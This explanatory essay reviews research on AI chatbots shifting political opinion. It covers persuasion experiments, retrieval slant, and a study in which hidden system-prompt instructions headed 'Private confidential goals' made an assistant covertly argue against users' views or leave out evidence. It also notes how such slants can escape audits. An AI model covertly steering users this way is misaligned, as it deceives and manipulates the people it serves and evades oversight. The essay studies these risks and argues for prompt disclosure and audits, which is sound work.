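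The researchers estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, averaging the percentage reductions across topics. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by about 8 points on average, and the warnings prevented about 2 points of that shift, which is closer to a quarter. Neither figure is precise because the amount of persuasion varied so much between topics. Still, a warning of a few sentences clearly reduced persuasion. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

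The general note in the Leiden experiment, by contrast, was partly reassuring. It said that developers work to reduce bias and that ChatGPT is a helpful tool, and it didn't mention that anyone might use it to persuade people. The effect of a warning may also depend on the subject. Telling people that an AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly make their beliefs in conspiracy theories harder to change, and Orchinik and Rand say their result for political attitudes may not apply to factual beliefs.

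The warnings reduced persuasion without significantly lowering people's general trust in AI. By contrast, in two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation* found that discrediting AI in advance lowered trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Rebutting the article's claims did reduce its influence. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore a poor guide to how easily an AI could change people's minds.

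### As AI becomes a political issue

Politicians on the left and right have accused AI of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe Trump's complaints about "woke" AI and Musk's complaints about its training data. Prominent Democrats have argued that models reproduce racial and gender biases, and some left-wing organisers have started a "QuitGPT" campaign over the industry's political donations.

Republicans and Democrats are starting to view some AI companies differently. In its annual Harris poll, Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap is only 1 point. But people can admire a company and still think its chatbot is biased. In the Leiden control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them.

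AI also seems to lose any appearance of neutrality when people know a campaign is using it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk to them. The researchers varied whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

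On seven-point scales, people judged the chatbot less acceptable than the human by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and felt a slightly greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. People generally judged the chatbot more harshly even when it was only offering information, so they weren't just reacting to being persuaded by a machine.

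Yet they were just as willing to talk to the chatbot. The study measured reactions to a short description, so it can't show how many would have taken part or whether the chatbot would have persuaded them. But it gives little reason to think disapproval alone would keep people away from AI campaigners.

### Helping the truth and helping falsehood

In the Leiden experiment, ChatGPT was truthful and argued for the view that most economists hold, so the warnings made it less able to correct mistaken beliefs. If it had argued for a falsehood, the same loss of influence would have been welcome. A reputation for neutrality makes people less likely to resist a source, whether its claims are true or false.

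As a rough calculation, suppose that a chatbot argues for the truth in 90 conversations out of 100 and for a falsehood in 10, and is equally persuasive in both. With the shifts from the Leiden experiment, the net movement towards the truth is 80 × 1.20 = 96 points without a warning and 80 × 0.86 = 69 points with the strong warning. Making people suspicious of everything the chatbot writes would therefore do more harm than good unless the chatbot was wrong more than half the time.

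But that calculation gives every falsehood the same weight and assumes they are spread across many subjects. An operator that slanted only one subject, such as a rent cap about to go to a vote, could do far more harm than the count suggests. A general warning would then make many good answers less persuasive to give some protection against a few bad ones. A specific warning about the chatbot's answers on rent control would be much better, but somebody would first have to discover the slant.

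Accusing a chatbot of bias can make it less persuasive even if the accusation is false. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, which made it less persuasive to both groups. Anyone whose claims a chatbot keeps correcting therefore has an incentive to call it biased. Operators have an incentive to make it look neutral, because that can protect their influence whether or not its answers are balanced. Independent tests of balance could make a chatbot's reputation more accurate, but only if people hear about the results and believe them over the accusations.

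The finding that arguments matter more than reputation is not very reassuring. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information persuade people most but tend to be the least accurate. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, points out that if the message itself persuades people, almost anyone can buy influence cheaply.

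An operator whose chatbot has lost its reputation could also hide that it is a chatbot. Goel warns that falling trust in AI would give people a reason to put human names on AI-generated messages. In the experiment with false beliefs, the only label that made ChatGPT more persuasive was one that called it an expert.

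## Could a source trusted as neutral shift public opinion unnoticed?

In May 2025 Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The claims were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with what users had asked. A more careful operator could instruct a chatbot to favour one side in its choice of facts and sources, but only when somebody asked about South Africa, and most users would see nothing odd in the answer.

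### Slants that no owner ordered

The pages a chatbot retrieves can also slant its answers. NewsGuard's audit of election answers, published in *Politico* in September 2026, found that nearly half cited a partisan site made to look like local news. A voter who asked about Alaska's Senate race might see *The Alaska Navigator* cited without learning that the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind it. Novaknown reports that in 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

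Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although NewsGuard had chosen six of each. NewsGuard points out that the progressive networks published much more during the period. A chatbot may therefore lean towards whichever side publishes more, even if nobody at the AI company intends it.

The rates for individual chatbots ran from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each gave only 24 answers, so the gap is between 7 answers and 17. NewsGuard built its prompts around sites it already knew to be partisan, so chatbots probably cite those sites less often when asked ordinary election questions. It also counted citations, which doesn't show how many answers were slanted or whether anyone believed them.

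Search engines have much the same problem. In its test of foreign propaganda, NPR found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. But a search result shows the site's own headline, which may reveal its politics, while a chatbot restates the page in the same even tone it uses for everything else.

A third possibility is that most models lean the same way. The default answers of most leading models please liberals more than conservatives, and AI search answers are less varied than pages of links. If the models share a lean, people won't escape it by switching chatbots or notice it by comparing two.

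### What open persuasion can do

These slants matter only if they change minds. The largest experiments on this test open persuasion, in which researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Averaged across versions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the AI's side. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

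The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 |
| Open models that send the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

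The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind, then used it to choose between drafts. This increased the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. An organisation that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need to own a leading model. It also doesn't need to know much about the people it targets, since tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

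More persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across all versions.

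The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, more of its claims were false but it persuaded people no better. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a model which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". An operator who pushes users hard would therefore leave errors for fact-checkers to find, but one who accepted a smaller effect could use true facts and leave out the inconvenient ones.

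Views of candidates moved less than views of policies. A companion study in *Nature* had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted by more than 10 points. The difference isn't surprising, because most people have stronger opinions about Trump than about psychedelics.

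The researchers repeated the election experiment in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". The difference could also reflect differences in the arguments that the candidates and their supporters make, which the models would have learned from. The pattern held across different models, so a user who consulted a second chatbot could easily have met the same imbalance.

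Newer models can persuade people more than campaign advertisements do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. After a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college fees, support was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group. A campaign-style video raised it by 13.5 points. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least, though both beat the video. In the first of two experiments, no chatbot refused to argue the side the researchers gave it.

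The comparison with advertising slightly favors the chatbots, because the video lasted under a minute, while the chatbot wrote about 600 words and answered objections. Not every study found that facts persuade best. Instructing GPT-4.1 to use evidence made it clearly less persuasive (12.7 points, compared with 17.1 for a plain instruction to persuade), so the advantage of facts that Hackenburg and colleagues found may depend on the model.

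In all these experiments, people had agreed to join a study and then talked about politics. In the election experiments, they also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Outside experiments, most people ask chatbots about other things.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to study how a slanted one affects users in ordinary use. Like ChatGPT, it offered web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if users preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. They were paid to use the assistant for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it.

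In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers added a section headed "Private confidential goals" to the system prompt, instructing the assistant to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, the assistant was supposed to add a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation and only if it fitted naturally.

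Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 did too, but in the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and the assistant could bring it up in everyday conversations about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page, and exposure rose to 60% by the end. Even with these additions, the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

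After eight weeks, the covert group's views had moved 0.034 SD further towards the assistant's side than those of people who used the ordinary assistant. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum, the covert arguments shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation shifted 21%.

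The covert arguments may have had no effect. The plausible range for the estimated effect of 0.034 runs from zero to 0.069, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed a difference. The result was statistically significant because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction only.

Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Among people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side because they were in the covert group, the estimated shift was still only 0.068 SD. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for UBI later heard more than twice as many arguments about it, but their views shifted no more than other people's. The arguments were also short, with 54 words about UBI in a typical covert conversation compared with 212 in a typical open one.

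The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, which made it look more effective. They cancelled a later survey that would have shown how much of the effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect did in Britain, between 0.13 and 0.15 SD would have remained after a month, still about four times the covert effect.

Some people sensed that something was wrong. The covert group was slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased (0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (0.11 SD each). Velez and colleagues conclude that an operator would lose users by persuading them covertly, and that arguing harder would make detection easier. But an operator might accept a loss this small. The group trusted and used the assistant about as much as everyone else did, although the payments would have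 kept some people from leaving.

### When the user brings up the topic

In July, before the main experiment, the same researchers ran a shorter one on the same assistant, with a more worrying result. They paid people to discuss social media with it. For half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. If it searched the web, it was to look for evidence of benefits and cite sources that supported them. For the other half, its instructions were to give a balanced account.

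The slanted assistant moved people's views by 0.168 standard deviations (SD). Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD, and for several more weeks it was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. After nine weeks it was about 0.03 SD and no longer statistically detectable.

| Experiment | Who brought up the topic | Shift in views |
|---|---|---|
| Covert arguments about UBI for eight weeks | The assistant, when it found an opening | 0.034 SD |
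| Slanted answers about social media | The user, at the researchers' request | 0.168 SD |
| One open conversation about UBI | A chatbot in the researchers' survey | 0.36 SD |

Velez and colleagues used this experiment to check that hidden instructions could change attitudes at all. They describe it as closer to an open conversation, which is true in one respect, since the researchers chose the topic. But the assistant never revealed its aim, and it influenced people mainly through its choice of evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot whether rent control lowers rents is in a similar position. They brought up the subject and want to hear about it, so the assistant doesn't need an excuse to discuss it at length.

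The effect was strongest on people's beliefs about the evidence. Participants became less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people's mental health, and that scientists consider it harmful (both by nearly 0.19 SD). Their support for banning under-16s from social media barely changed. A slanted information source may therefore change people's factual beliefs more than their votes, at least in the short run. The belief about scientists was among the slowest to recover and was still about 0.1 SD lower after eight weeks.

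This experiment is weaker evidence than the main one. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, the two experiments covered different subjects, and paid participants may discuss a topic for longer than they would outside a study. It is also unclear how many participants noticed the slant. Still, with 2,922 people answering the first survey, an effect of 0.168 SD is too large to attribute to chance.

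### What the small effect leaves open

People rarely discuss politics with chatbots, which limits how far a slant on political questions could spread. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75%. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss these subjects about once every two weeks.

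The possible effect on a vote can be estimated roughly. In the UBI experiment, a shift of 0.36 SD corresponded to 21 percentage points. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a shift of 0.168 SD would correspond to about 10 points. In October 2026, 8% of Americans were using chatbots for election information. If half of them used a chatbot that gave slanted answers about a rent cap, and all of them voted, the result would move by about 0.4 points. That could reverse a vote of 50.3% to 49.7%, but few votes are that close.

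The true figure could be smaller, because people who ask about politics tend to be more engaged and harder to persuade, and because the effect fades. It could be larger if AI search summaries had the same slant, since far more people see them. Nobody seems to have tested slanted summaries on voters over several weeks.

Velez and colleagues also changed only the system prompt in their main experiment. They didn't train a model to persuade, a method that worked well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, or slant the sources the assistant retrieved. They think biased sources could have a larger effect than their instruction did, and note growing concern about political groups that write pages for AI systems to find. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election.

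The experiment also can't measure a lean that all models share. It compared a slanted assistant with an ordinary one, and both ran on the same models. If DeepSeek and Claude already nudged people in one direction, they would have done so in every group, and the comparison would not have revealed it. To measure a shared lean, researchers would have to compare people who use chatbots with similar people who don't, over months or years.

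### A pull towards experts

A shared lean towards the evidence might be a good thing. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models shift influence back towards experts, after social media shifted it away. On social media, a confident amateur can reach more people than a specialist. A chatbot has learned from textbooks and journals as well as social media, and its developer has customers who need accurate answers. The chatbot therefore tends to pass on what most specialists think, and can do so in plain language, at any hour, and in reply to a person's own objections.

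Several experiments fit this argument. ChatGPT moved Americans towards the view that most economists hold, chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and British adults who researched political topics with a chatbot became better informed. Few of those people would have read a journal article. Chatbots could shift public opinion in this way without their owners planning it, and often for the better.

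But if people rely on the same few models, they will share those models' mistakes. Suppose five neighbours each consult a different source about rent control, each source is right 80% of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently. The majority will then be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead ask the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. The neighbours will also all agree, so no disagreement will prompt them to look further. The actual loss of accuracy would be smaller, because real newspapers and websites copy from each other and so already share some mistakes.

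Expert consensus can also be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and the few researchers who suspected bacteria turned out to be right. A chatbot that repeated the consensus in 1982 would have talked patients out of the correct explanation. It would have done less harm if it had described the strength of the evidence and the dissenters' views, which is a good reason to train models to do both.

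The argument also assumes that models convey expert opinion accurately. Lee and colleagues tested models on economic findings and found that they were right only 60–70% of the time, and did worse when the evidence favoured the market side. Expertise also settles only the factual part of a political question, so a model that presented economists' preferences as findings would give economists influence their expertise doesn't justify.

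### Can anyone catch a hidden slant?

**Publishing system prompts** directly guards against the kind of change that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour. Anyone who read the prompt in the UBI experiment would have seen the section headed "Private confidential goals". A public record of each change would also make it harder to alter a prompt quietly in the week before an election.

However, outsiders need to be able to confirm that the published prompt is the one the product uses. Publishing the prompt also doesn't address a slant that comes from training or from the pages a system retrieves. Vargiu and Nai therefore call for developers to disclose what they train models to do after pretraining. Disclosure would help most with the methods that made models more persuasive in the British experiments, but a stated aim such as "be helpful" could hide much of what that training does.

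Outside audits can catch a slant whatever its cause, because it has to appear in the answers. Velez and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and looking for a change, which requires a record of its earlier answers. A single score is less useful. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the midterm elections is materially flawed, counting factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed only on lean or sources. With a failure rate that high, one more failed answer wouldn't reveal that an owner had interfered.

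The UBI experiment shows how an audit could miss a slant. The assistant argued against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519, depending on what each person already thought. An auditor who asked about UBI from new accounts might have found nothing, and one who averaged the assistant's answers across all users would have seen arguments on both sides. Auditors would need test accounts that express different political views and have months of ordinary conversation history. They could also ask real users to donate their conversations, which an operator couldn't easily prepare for.

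Auditors also have to look for omissions. In the social media experiment, a reader could have checked every claim and found it true, because the instruction was to leave out the harms. Auditors would catch this by comparing the answer with a list of what a good answer should include, or by asking the same question from opposite sides, as tests of even-handedness do. They can't do either for every subject, so they should probably concentrate on matters about to go to a vote and those in which the chatbot's owner has an interest.

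**A choice of providers** limits how many people any one owner can reach. It also lets users switch when they object to what an owner has done, as Grok's critics could. But users won't switch over a slant they haven't noticed, and in the UBI experiment the covert arguments barely changed how participants felt about the assistant. Choice also doesn't help much when competing chatbots retrieve the same partisan pages or lean the same way. It may even make things worse if people pick the chatbot that agrees with them.

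Warning everyone that chatbots may be biased is a poor substitute for these measures. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning can make a chatbot less persuasive when it is right. Audits would work best if auditors could read published prompts, to see what instructions the operator admits to giving, and compare the chatbot's answers with those of competitors.
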